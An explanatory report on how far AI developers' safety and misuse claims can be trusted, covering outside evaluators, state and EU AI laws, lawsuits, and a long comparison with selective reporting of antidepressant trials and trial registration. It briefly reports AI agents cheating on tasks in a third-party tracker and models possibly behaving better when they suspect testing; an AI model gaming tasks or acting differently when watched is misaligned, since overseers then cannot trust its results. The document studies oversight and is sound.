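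In November 2026, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Arrangement | Scope | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, August | Seven agreed questions | Could redact; cut nothing important, according to METR |
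| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim, October | One section of a risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, November | METR controlled its methods; Anthropic could decline requests | Could redact; removed most of the most informative evidence |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, announced in October | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | Can require narrow redactions; no veto |
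| OpenAI's four assessors, announced in November | Agreed with each assessor | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The right to a delay matters because a risk assessment is most useful while the model it covers is still the newest. A review that arrives after the next model is in use is mostly of historical interest.

Both companies' terms are better than a veto, which would let a company keep readers from learning that an unfavourable review existed. METR can now tell readers when a redaction affected its conclusions, so they at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

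Dependence on access is a bigger problem for METR than money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out holding Anthropic shares or depending on the company financially. An evaluator that lost access could still test public models, but it couldn't do most of the work described here.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties like these would have to step aside.

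The point about authority is correct. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The charge that METR is too friendly is harder to settle. In May, October and November, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence but agreed with its conclusion. This could be because the risk really was low, or because METR was willing to criticise Anthropic's reasoning but reluctant to call the company dangerous. A review in which METR rejected Anthropic's conclusion would help distinguish between these explanations.

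None of this work has dealt with the threat reports. METR's list of publications goes back to 2023 and includes no review of a company's account of people misusing its models. The new assessors also mostly study models. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, Transluce builds tools for examining what models do, and Goodfire studies their inner workings. To check Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent for GTG-1002, someone would need the hackers' conversations with Claude and experience investigating break-ins. METR's team inside Anthropic may be able to get the conversations, but its six members have a long list of catastrophic risks to assess and probably won't spend their time on a year-old espionage case.

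### Tests that need no permission

Anyone who can pay for access to a model can test it without its developer's approval. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

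These differences are large, and they're useful because the same tester applied the same test to every company's model. Google made both the third-best model in this comparison and the worst, so a claim about a company's models in general isn't very informative.

The small differences at the top deserve less attention. If Gray Swan ran each of the 25 scenarios equally often, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4 percent. A single scenario could therefore explain the whole gap between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's, but not a score of 50 percent. A slightly different set of scenarios might reverse the two models' order.

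Gray Swan sells testing and protection for AI systems, and a public ranking with alarming numbers attracts customers. It has also tested models for some of the developers it ranks. Neither fact gives it an obvious reason to favour OpenAI over Google. A competitor could check the ranking by running its own scenarios, but nobody can run a similar check on the examples that Anthropic showed METR.

But tests like these cover only what a customer can access. They can't show how many people misuse a model, how many of them the developer catches, or what happens inside the company before a model goes on sale. In principle, a tester could pose as a criminal and see how long the developer took to close the account, which would give a rough idea of the detection rate. But that would break the developers' rules, and some versions would be illegal.

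Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's risk report lists this as a limitation, under the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Outside testers have the same problem.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have started to require some disclosure, but mostly about catastrophic risk. The clearest example is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in it.

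The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model also has to play a particular role, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Misuse counts as a critical safety incident only when a catastrophic risk has led to harm.

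Almost nothing in a typical threat report would qualify. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people and injured about 25, which is below the threshold even if every injury was serious. Nobody has reported a billion dollars in damage from GTG-1002. If a developer stops a plot before anyone gets hurt, it has no incident to report, however serious the plot was.

The public doesn't see the incident reports that developers file. California exempts them from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to hand over the conversations behind the misuse cases they publish, whereas drug companies give regulators the files behind their trials.

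SB 53 prohibits a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. This rule could plausibly cover Anthropic's claim that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, but it almost certainly doesn't cover a claim to have shut down a dating scam.

Even where the rule applies, a developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Anthropic could probably have used that defence for anything it wrote about its classifiers before it noticed the gap. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law's strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so for the smallest of these the maximum fine for one false statement is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

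The law may do more by protecting whistleblowers. Employees often know whether a statement about a safeguard is true, and a developer cannot legally punish those who tell the authorities about a violation of the law or a serious danger from catastrophic risk.

New York based its RAISE Act on California's approach. From January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee developers and publish annual reports. The attorney general will be able to sue over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, the act is aimed at incidents that happened, so developers do not have to report banning a would-be attacker.

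Illinois went further with SB 315, which will require independent annual audits of large developers from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A required annual audit is harder to schedule around bad news than a voluntary one, and a developer can't cancel it if it dislikes the result. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework could find no fault with a company whose threat reports were misleading, unless the framework covered those reports.

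Auditors also need definite claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing and verification is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra has seen the evidence firsthand, as one of the investigators who spent six days at OpenAI. Claims about misuse should be easier to audit, because they concern whether particular events happened.

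The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers somewhat more. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the code describes one way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on companies whether or not they sign. Signatories send reports on their most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office. The public gets summaries at most, and only where publishing them would help to assess or reduce serious risks.

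The European threshold for a serious incident is much lower than California's. A single death can qualify if a model directly or indirectly led to it, and signatories must make a first report within ten days. A shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge might therefore qualify, though a developer could argue that its chatbot hadn't contributed. Misuse that a developer stopped in time still wouldn't qualify. Under the AI Act, a company that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that is a far bigger penalty than any in the American state laws.

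### Investigations and lawsuits

Ordinary consumer law may cover more than any of these AI laws, because it has no threshold of 50 casualties. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers about almost anything, and it has long expected advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. It could therefore act against a company that advertised a safeguard as effective before testing it, even if the safeguard turned out to work.

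In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena isn't an accusation, and the commission hasn't found that either company broke the law.

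Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. California is suing separately over the Hugging Face break-in.

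These cases could produce better evidence about safeguards than the companies have volunteered, because a court can order a company to hand over internal test results and emails. But they could also produce very little, because companies often settle such suits without admitting anything and judges can keep commercially sensitive documents sealed. The Tumbler Ridge families' lawsuits may be the best chance of seeing one decision from inside the company, since a court could order OpenAI to produce the conversations it refused to give British Columbia.

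## How far has selective reporting distorted the medical record?

The files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are a faster and more reliable way than a lawsuit to find out what a company left unpublished about a new drug. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to give the FDA the results of all the trials it ran to win approval, including the ones that went badly. Medical journals print only what someone submits and an editor accepts. Comparing the FDA's files with the journals shows how much that selection matters, and some of the best-known comparisons concern antidepressants.

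The company also has to tell the FDA in advance what each trial will measure and how it will analyse the results. Afterwards it must report that analysis and hand over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians use to check the company's work. So the company can't hide a failed trial from the FDA, or switch to a more flattering measure after seeing the results.

### 74 trials in the files, 51 in the journals

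For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, including Prozac and Zoloft, with 12,564 patients in total. They then searched for a journal article on each trial, and if they couldn't find one, they asked the manufacturer.

The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning the drug clearly beat a placebo on the measure the company had named in advance. Journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, which the FDA had judged negative or questionable, only three were published that way, 11 were published as if they had succeeded, and 22 weren't published at all. A psychiatrist who read every article would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94 percent. The FDA had counted 38 in 74, or 51 percent.

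Success rates can mislead, because a trial that just misses counts the same as a complete flop. Turner and colleagues therefore also compared *effect sizes*, which measure how much better patients did on the drug than on placebo:

effect size = (average result on the drug − average result on placebo) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely individual patients' results vary. If it is 8 points on a scale of depression symptoms, an effect size of 0.31 means that patients on the drug improved by about 2.5 points more than patients on placebo, and 0.41 means about 3.3 points more. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

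The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so selective reporting had inflated it by about a third. The inflation ranged from 11 to 69 percent across the 12 drugs.

All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers combined all the trials of each drug. In an interview in *Understanding Antidepressant Research*, Turner (2009) explained that patients in almost every trial did at least slightly better on the drug, but the difference was often too small to be statistically significant (large enough that chance alone would rarely produce it).

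We should expect about half of the trials of drugs like these to succeed. If a drug's true effect size is 0.31 and a company gives it to 75 patients and a placebo to another 75, roughly the usual size for these trials, the result will be significant slightly less than half the time. The 94 percent success rate is odd because, even if the true effect size had been the 0.41 reported in the journals, only about 70 percent of trials that size should have succeeded. A suspicious reader could therefore have noticed that there were too many successes without seeing the FDA's files, but could not have known which trials were missing or what they had found.

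### Missing studies and altered outcomes

Selective reporting inflated the results because some trials were never published and others were published with a different main result. The second practice includes *outcome switching*, or reporting different results from those declared in advance without disclosing the change. In all 11 trials that were wrongly presented as successes, the measure declared to the FDA had shown no significant benefit. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable one.

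Turner and colleagues also used the FDA's numbers to calculate the effect size for the published trials, which lets readers estimate how much each mechanism contributed.

| Trials | Source of the results | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| All 74 | FDA | 0.31 |
| The 51 published trials | FDA | 0.37 |
| The 51 published trials | Journals | 0.41 |

Leaving out the 23 unpublished trials raised the average by 0.06, and reporting the others more favourably raised it by another 0.04, so missing trials distorted it somewhat more. But switched outcomes are probably harder for readers to guard against, because an article with a switched outcome looks like any other, whereas a reader who learns that a trial is missing can at least ask for it.

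In a milder form of the second mechanism, the article reports the disappointing result but the summary at the top is still upbeat. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. Journals published 25 of the 52 trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable. Ten of the 25 had become positive through omitted or switched outcomes, and in five more the summary concluded that the treatment worked. A doctor who read only the summaries of the 77 published articles would therefore have learned of at most 10 failed trials, although about half of all the trials had failed.

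Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had never submitted the missing trials or journals had rejected them. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning trials, draws on later research and mainly blames researchers and sponsors who never submit their disappointing results.

Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, however. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, a review of 347 trials that ethics committees approved in 2016, found that about a fifth had no results available, and that companies made results available more often than other sponsors did. Academics with no drug to sell can still lose interest in a trial that didn't work.

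The 2008 study covered only one type of drug, and it examined whether the drugs worked but not whether they were safe. The researchers also excluded articles that combined several trials, so they probably counted some trials published in those articles as unpublished.

The public part of the FDA's files was also incomplete. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, another group of researchers asked the FDA for everything it could release on six of the same drugs. The average improvements were missing for nine trials, none of which had shown a significant benefit. The researchers found the averages for four of these trials on a drug company's website.

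### Four newer drugs

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had run 30 trials of these drugs. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 negative ones. Of the other eight negative trials, six were unpublished and two were published as positive.

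This was a clear improvement, since journals had accurately reported only about one in ten negative trials of the older drugs. The average effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the files, so the inflation had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05.

The two negative trials that appeared as positive show that a company can make a result look positive with small changes to the analysis. Both tested desvenlafaxine, and neither found a significant benefit. A single article combined them and accounted for patients who had dropped out using a different method from the declared one, which made the combined result significant. Combining the trials wouldn't have been enough on its own, because when Turner and colleagues pooled them using the declared method, the effect size was 0.10, small enough to be due to chance. The article did give the separate results of the two trials, starting on the fifth page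 of its results section.

The averages also hide large differences between the drugs:

| Drug and year of approval | Positive trials | Negative trials | Negative trials reported accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desvenlafaxine (2008) | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Vilazodone (2011) | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Levomilnacipran (2013) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Vortioxetine (2013) | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Journals published two trials of vilazodone, both successful. The FDA had seven, and the other five had all failed. A review article that discussed those five used the words "astonishingly unfavorable". Vilazodone's effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files. For the two drugs approved in 2013, the journals gave practically the same picture as the FDA.

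The two newest drugs had the cleanest records, which is encouraging, and new rules on registering trials may have helped. But there were only four drugs, and a company often has one publication strategy for all its trials of a drug, so the 30 trials aren't 30 independent pieces of evidence. Turner and colleagues also couldn't test whether the remaining inflation of 0.05 was statistically significant.

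The inflation disappeared when they counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, with an effect size of 0.33 in both sources. But the FDA decides which doses to approve partly by how well they did in the trials, so leaving out the other doses also leaves out many of the failures. The broader comparison is probably the better test of whether doctors reading the journals could learn what the trials had found.

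### Case reports and side effects

A developer's test of a safeguard resembles a drug trial because in both, someone plans a measurement and gets a number. A threat report is more like a medical case report, in which doctors describe what happened to one or a few patients.

Case reports have been very useful. Doctors first described AIDS in them, and *The clinical case report* (Nissen and Wynn, 2014) lists detecting new phenomena and drug side effects among their main strengths. They are much less reliable as evidence that a treatment works. Misleading or misunderstood case reports helped start a fashion for treating bleeding ulcers by freezing the stomach.

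In *Case reports describing treatments in the emergency medicine literature*, Richason, Paulson and colleagues (2009) checked whether 85 case reports about treatments included each of 11 kinds of information. Nearly all gave the patient's age and sex, and 90 percent described the outcome properly. Only about a quarter discussed whether something other than the treatment might explain the recovery. Just two gave the number of other patients who had received the same treatment, whether or not it worked.

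In one of the case reports, a patient with intractable hiccups recovered after the Heimlich manoeuvre, normally a treatment for choking. The doctors didn't say how many other hiccup patients they had tried it on without success. Threat reports likewise don't say how often the safeguards they describe failed.

Regulators also collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. These databases are far larger than any set of case reports, but they have the same main weakness. The FDA warns users of its database that nobody has confirmed the information in the reports, that a report doesn't show the drug caused the problem, and that users can't estimate from the reports how often a side effect occurs.

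Most side effects never reach these databases. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers used intensive methods to find side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94 percent had not. Among studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85 percent. The true rates may be higher, because intensive searches can miss side effects too.

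Even severe drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4 percent of 674 cases had reached the national monitoring programme.

A legal duty to report side effects doesn't guarantee that people report them either. Swiss health workers must report serious side effects, including any that put someone in hospital. Yet Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, found that four Swiss hospitals together had averaged only 18 reports a year. The researchers used diagnosis codes to pick out likely cases from the second half of 2023, read 814 patients' records, and stopped after confirming 200 admissions caused by drugs.

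They estimated that the four hospitals had about 500 such admissions a year, so the usual 18 reports would have covered less than 4 percent of them. The share was actually lower, because some of the 18 concerned side effects that hadn't caused an admission. The work wasn't especially hard, since screening a record typically took one minute and preparing and sending a report took eight.

A sharp rise in reports, like Switzerland's in 2023, doesn't necessarily mean that medicines have become far more dangerous. Changes in the law can also increase the number of reports. According to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, the rise in reports to Europe's database seems to come mainly from patients and other members of the public reporting non-serious side effects after the rules changed. Counts of banned accounts and police referrals are hard to interpret for the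 same reason.

Drug trials should capture side effects better than voluntary reports do, because researchers follow every patient, but much of what they record never reaches a journal. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed research that compared published articles with unpublished documents about the same trials. Typically, 46 percent of the articles contained information on side effects, against 95 percent of the unpublished documents. In the median comparison, someone reading only the published versions would have missed 64 percent of the side effects.

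Even so, the missing information often didn't change the conclusion. Golder and colleagues found 20 analyses that estimated a risk with and without unpublished data. Adding the data made most estimates more precise but usually didn't markedly change the direction of the risk or its statistical significance. Similarly, METR still agreed that the risk was probably low, despite the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public.

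### What carries over to AI

Like drug companies, AI developers gain when their results look good, and they hold results that nobody else has seen. These are the two conditions that matter most for selective reporting. The antidepressant studies show that a company in that position can make a success rate of 51 percent look like 94 percent without inventing any results.

In one way AI developers have more freedom than the drug companies had, because they usually don't have to tell anyone in advance what they will measure. OpenAI published several measures of its GPT-5 update's improvement, which is more than most of the articles with switched outcomes did, but outsiders can't tell whether it planned from the start to lead with the one it chose. A developer that declares no outcomes in advance can't switch them, so the absence of switching is little evidence that it reported its results fairly.

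The comparison with drug trials is weaker when it comes to secrecy. Publishing a failed antidepressant trial doesn't make the drug work any worse, but publishing a safeguard's failures can help hackers who read the report. AI developers therefore have a legitimate reason, which drug companies mostly lack, to withhold failures. A safeguard's results can also go out of date much faster than a drug's, because attackers look for ways around it.

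Threat reports also describe events rather than experiments, so they have no equivalent of a drug trial's placebo group. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind GTG-1002, it did not leave a similar group of hackers alone for comparison. Nobody can calculate an effect size for the ban, so selective reporting could not have inflated one.

The direction of the bias is also harder to predict. A drug company benefits mostly from reporting that its drug works, but an AI developer can benefit from reporting both a frightening attack and a successful response. Its choice of cases could therefore exaggerate both the danger and its own skill. Readers might then overestimate the threat and underestimate how much of it gets past the safeguards.

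The biggest difference from medicine is that no complete record of misuse exists. The FDA can demand every trial because a company knows which trials it has run, but even a regulator that seized all of a developer's investigation files would get only the cases the developer had noticed. A developer can, however, keep a full list of its safeguard tests, so someone could in principle compare that list with what it published, as Turner and colleagues did with drug trials.

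A public list of safeguard tests would be useful even without the results. *Selective outcome reporting and non-reporting in trials of psychedelic drugs* (Cristea, Tomei and colleagues, 2025) used a public register to find trials of esketamine, psilocybin and MDMA. Of 56 trials that had ended or whose status was unknown, 16 had no results anywhere. The researchers could count and name these 16 trials, but they couldn't tell whether the trials had gone well or badly. For most safeguard tests, outsiders can't even count how many have gone unreported.

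### Why medicine's figures don't transfer

The medical evidence is a good reason to expect a developer's published test results to look better than its unpublished ones, but it doesn't show by how much. The 32 percent that selective reporting added to the antidepressants' apparent effect is therefore not a sound discount for safeguard claims. If a developer reports that a filter blocks 99 percent of harmful requests, dividing by 1.32 gives 75 percent. That would raise the estimated failure rate from 1 percent to 25 percent without any new evidence about the filter.

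The figure doesn't even apply reliably from one antidepressant to another. Inflation ranged from 11 to 69 percent among the older drugs. Among the newer ones, it was about 75 percent for vilazodone and near zero for vortioxetine, although the same regulator reviewed both drugs for the same illness.

The 94 percent figure for unreported side effects is also a poor estimate of how much misuse AI developers miss. It comes largely from systems in which a busy doctor has to recognise a side effect and then decide to report it. AI developers use software that can scan conversations without waiting for a report. The share of misuse it catches may be far above 6 percent for clumsy scammers and far below that for careful spies.

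## Did trial registration fix the problem?

Registration fixed part of the problem. Doctors can now often find out that a trial took place and what its researchers planned to measure, which was much harder when companies ran the older antidepressant trials. But researchers still switch outcomes in registered trials, and about three in ten trials required by US law to report results haven't done so. Registration made selective reporting much easier to catch but did less to stop it, because few people check and hardly anyone is punished for breaking the rules.

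### How registration works

*Preregistration* means publicly recording, before anyone knows the results, what a study will measure and how its authors will report it. For drug trials this usually happens on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government website that opened in 2000. It works like this:

1. Before enrolling the first patient, the researchers create an entry giving the trial's purpose, its design, who can take part and which outcomes they will measure. They name a *primary outcome*, the measure on which the trial will succeed or fail, and usually several secondary ones.
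2. The register dates the entry and keeps the old versions. Researchers can change their plans later, but everyone can see that they did.
3. The researchers run the trial and, if the law covers it, post a summary of the results in the register.
4. Anyone can compare the original entry with the results, or notice that there aren't any.

The list of trials makes it harder to bury one, and the dated outcomes make it harder to switch them. Switching matters because a trial with many outcomes has many chances of a lucky result. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 5 percent, which means that a useless drug has a 95 percent chance of showing nothing on any one outcome. If researchers test it on 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant is:

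1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

About half of such flukes would make the drug look harmful. The chance of at least one that makes it look helpful is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40 percent. Real outcomes also tend to rise and fall together, which usually lowers that chance further. But if the researchers must name one outcome in advance, the chance of a fluke in the drug's favor on that outcome is only 2.5 percent.

Trial reporting can go wrong without anyone cheating. A researcher who sees that one measure of depression improved and another didn't can sincerely decide that the first was the better measure all along.

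### The rules, and how many researchers followed them

Journal editors required trial registration before Congress did. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes several of the most prestigious medical journals, announced that its member journals would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule took effect in September 2005. In 2007 the FDA Amendments Act required many American trials of drugs and medical devices to be registered no later than 21 days after the first patient enrols.

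Uptake was slow. Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018), in *Registration of published randomized trials*, combined 40 studies that had checked a total of 8,773 published trials. They estimated that researchers had registered 53 percent of such trials, but only 20 percent in advance. The registered share roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015, from 25 to 52 percent. (Trinquart and colleagues mention that they didn't register a protocol for their own review.)

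A late entry still shows that a trial exists, but it's weak evidence of what the researchers originally planned. Someone who registers a trial after analysing the data can list whichever outcome gave a favourable result as the one they planned to measure.

Many of those trials were in fields such as nursing and physiotherapy, where the US law often doesn't apply. DeVito and Goldacre, in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, found much better compliance among 27,645 trials that the law did cover. As of January 2021, researchers had registered 88 percent of them on time. But they found the trials by searching the register, which leaves out unregistered trials, so the true rate must be somewhat lower.

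### Fewer successful heart trials

The most striking evidence for registration comes from heart research. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them and none of the earlier ones.

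Kaplan and Irvin also looked at what the later researchers could have reported if they had been free to choose which results to emphasize. In 12 of the 25 trials, some other measure related to heart disease had improved significantly. The two real successes may already be among those 12, so between 12 and 14 of the later trials (48 to 56 percent) could have claimed some kind of success, compared with a success rate of 57 percent in the earlier trials.

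The timing suggests that registration caused the fall, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove it, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. All the unregistered trials came before 2000 and all the registered ones after, so anything else that changed around then could explain the fall just as well. Ordinary heart care had improved, for example, which left less room for new treatments to help. The institute had also become directly involved in running most of its large trials.

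Some other explanations look weak. About 60 percent of trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo, so the later drugs weren't tested against stronger alternatives more often. Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely if it had any effect.

The later trials had primary outcomes that were harder to improve, but this explains little of the fall. About half of the earlier trials used outcomes such as blood pressure or artery width, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events. Going by Kaplan and Irvin's list, about 7 of the 14 earlier trials that counted such events found a benefit, against 1 of 21 later ones.

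The dates are a bigger problem for the registration theory. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding in the 1990s, so most of their researchers probably registered partway through the trial. They may still have committed themselves before seeing the results, but these trials don't properly test the effect of registering before a trial starts.

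Deaths from all causes are also a useful comparison, because a death is hard to redefine after the fact. The treatment significantly reduced deaths in five of the earlier trials and in at most one of the later ones. This is weak evidence that the treatments' advantage over ordinary care really had shrunk, since a difference based on so few trials could easily be due to chance. Registration probably caused some of the drop from 57 to 8 percent, but is unlikely to have caused all of it.

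### Sixty-seven trials, 58 letters

A registered outcome protects readers only if someone compares it with the published article. A team at the University of Oxford tried this for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes what the team found and how the journals responded.

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT lets researchers change their outcomes after a trial begins, as long as the article discloses the change and gives a reason. The team therefore counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the researchers had disclosed the switch.

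Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed correcting. The articles correctly reported 76 percent of the primary outcomes declared in advance and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also included 365 outcomes that the researchers hadn't declared in advance and didn't identify as new. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials checked | Trials needing correction | Declared primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters published |
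|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 44% | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 25% | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 82% | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 71% | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 96% | 0 |

The figure of 58 out of 67 makes the articles sound more misleading than they probably were. One missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to be counted, and only 13 trials failed to report a primary outcome. The *New England Journal of Medicine* reported nearly all its primary outcomes correctly, but 20 of its trials still needed correction. Goldacre and colleagues didn't assess whether the changes made treatments look better. They cite an earlier review of eight studies that did, in which switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

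The journals' response to the letters is more worrying. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* published most of its letters, but only after 150 days on average. The *BMJ* published its two only as online comments, though it also issued a formal correction to one trial.

### What the editors and researchers objected to

Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* pointed out that any interested reader could compare an article with the register and the trial's protocol, the detailed plan that the journal publishes with the article. The journal deserves credit for publishing protocols, since 19 of its 22 trials had a protocol from before the trial began. But Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check each trial, and few doctors will spend that long checking a paper before deciding what to prescribe.

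Both *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* said they didn't have space for every declared outcome. But their articles also included undeclared outcomes, which weakens that explanation. Across the five journals, articles included an average of 5.4 undeclared outcomes per trial.

The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that declared outcomes can turn out to be badly chosen, and wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They were right that plans sometimes need to change, but CONSORT already allows for that. At the end of their own study, Goldacre and colleagues added two measures that weren't in their original plan, and said so in the article.

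The same editors complained, again with some justification, that register entries are often vague or out of date. For one trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes in two registers and a protocol, all from about the same time. But researchers who have declared several different primary outcomes can later point to whichever one succeeded, so contradictory entries give journals a reason to ask more questions.

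In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed responses from 20 research teams that had run the trials. One team complained of a "focus on the negative aspects of published studies", which didn't answer the criticism.

The PATHWAY-2 team, which tested blood pressure drugs, had a better argument. They replied that they had settled their outcomes before finding out which patients had taken which drug. If so, they couldn't have picked the outcome that made a drug look good. But under CONSORT, researchers should disclose any change made after a trial starts, because readers otherwise can't tell a harmless early change from a suspicious late one.

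The team that had complained about negativity also objected to how outcomes were counted. Its trial had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, and Goldacre and colleagues treated each measurement as a separate outcome. This one trial contributed 21 of the 365 undeclared outcomes. The total therefore depends a good deal on the counting method and should not be read as 365 separate attempts to mislead. Still, measuring depression at six points gives researchers several chances at a lucky result, though fewer than six unrelated measures would.

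The project's error rate seems to have been low. It published its working for every trial, and critics had good reason to look for mistakes. Goldacre and colleagues learned of two errors among 756 discrepancies. The *New England Journal of Medicine* accused them of several more in one hepatitis trial, but in one case the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

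### A law with no fines

The 2007 law also requires researchers to report results within a year of finishing data collection on the primary outcome. A regulation that took effect in January 2017 spelled out which trials the law covers, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains.

Many researchers miss the deadline for reporting results. DeVito and Goldacre found that, of the 8,863 trials due to report by January 2021, 39.5 percent had reported on time and 31.2 percent had not reported at all. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that, in its own analysis, 29.6 percent of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the register.

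The two figures are almost the same despite being five years apart, but they aren't strictly comparable. The FDA may have selected its trials differently and didn't disclose what period it had examined, as the law firm King & Spalding noted in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*.

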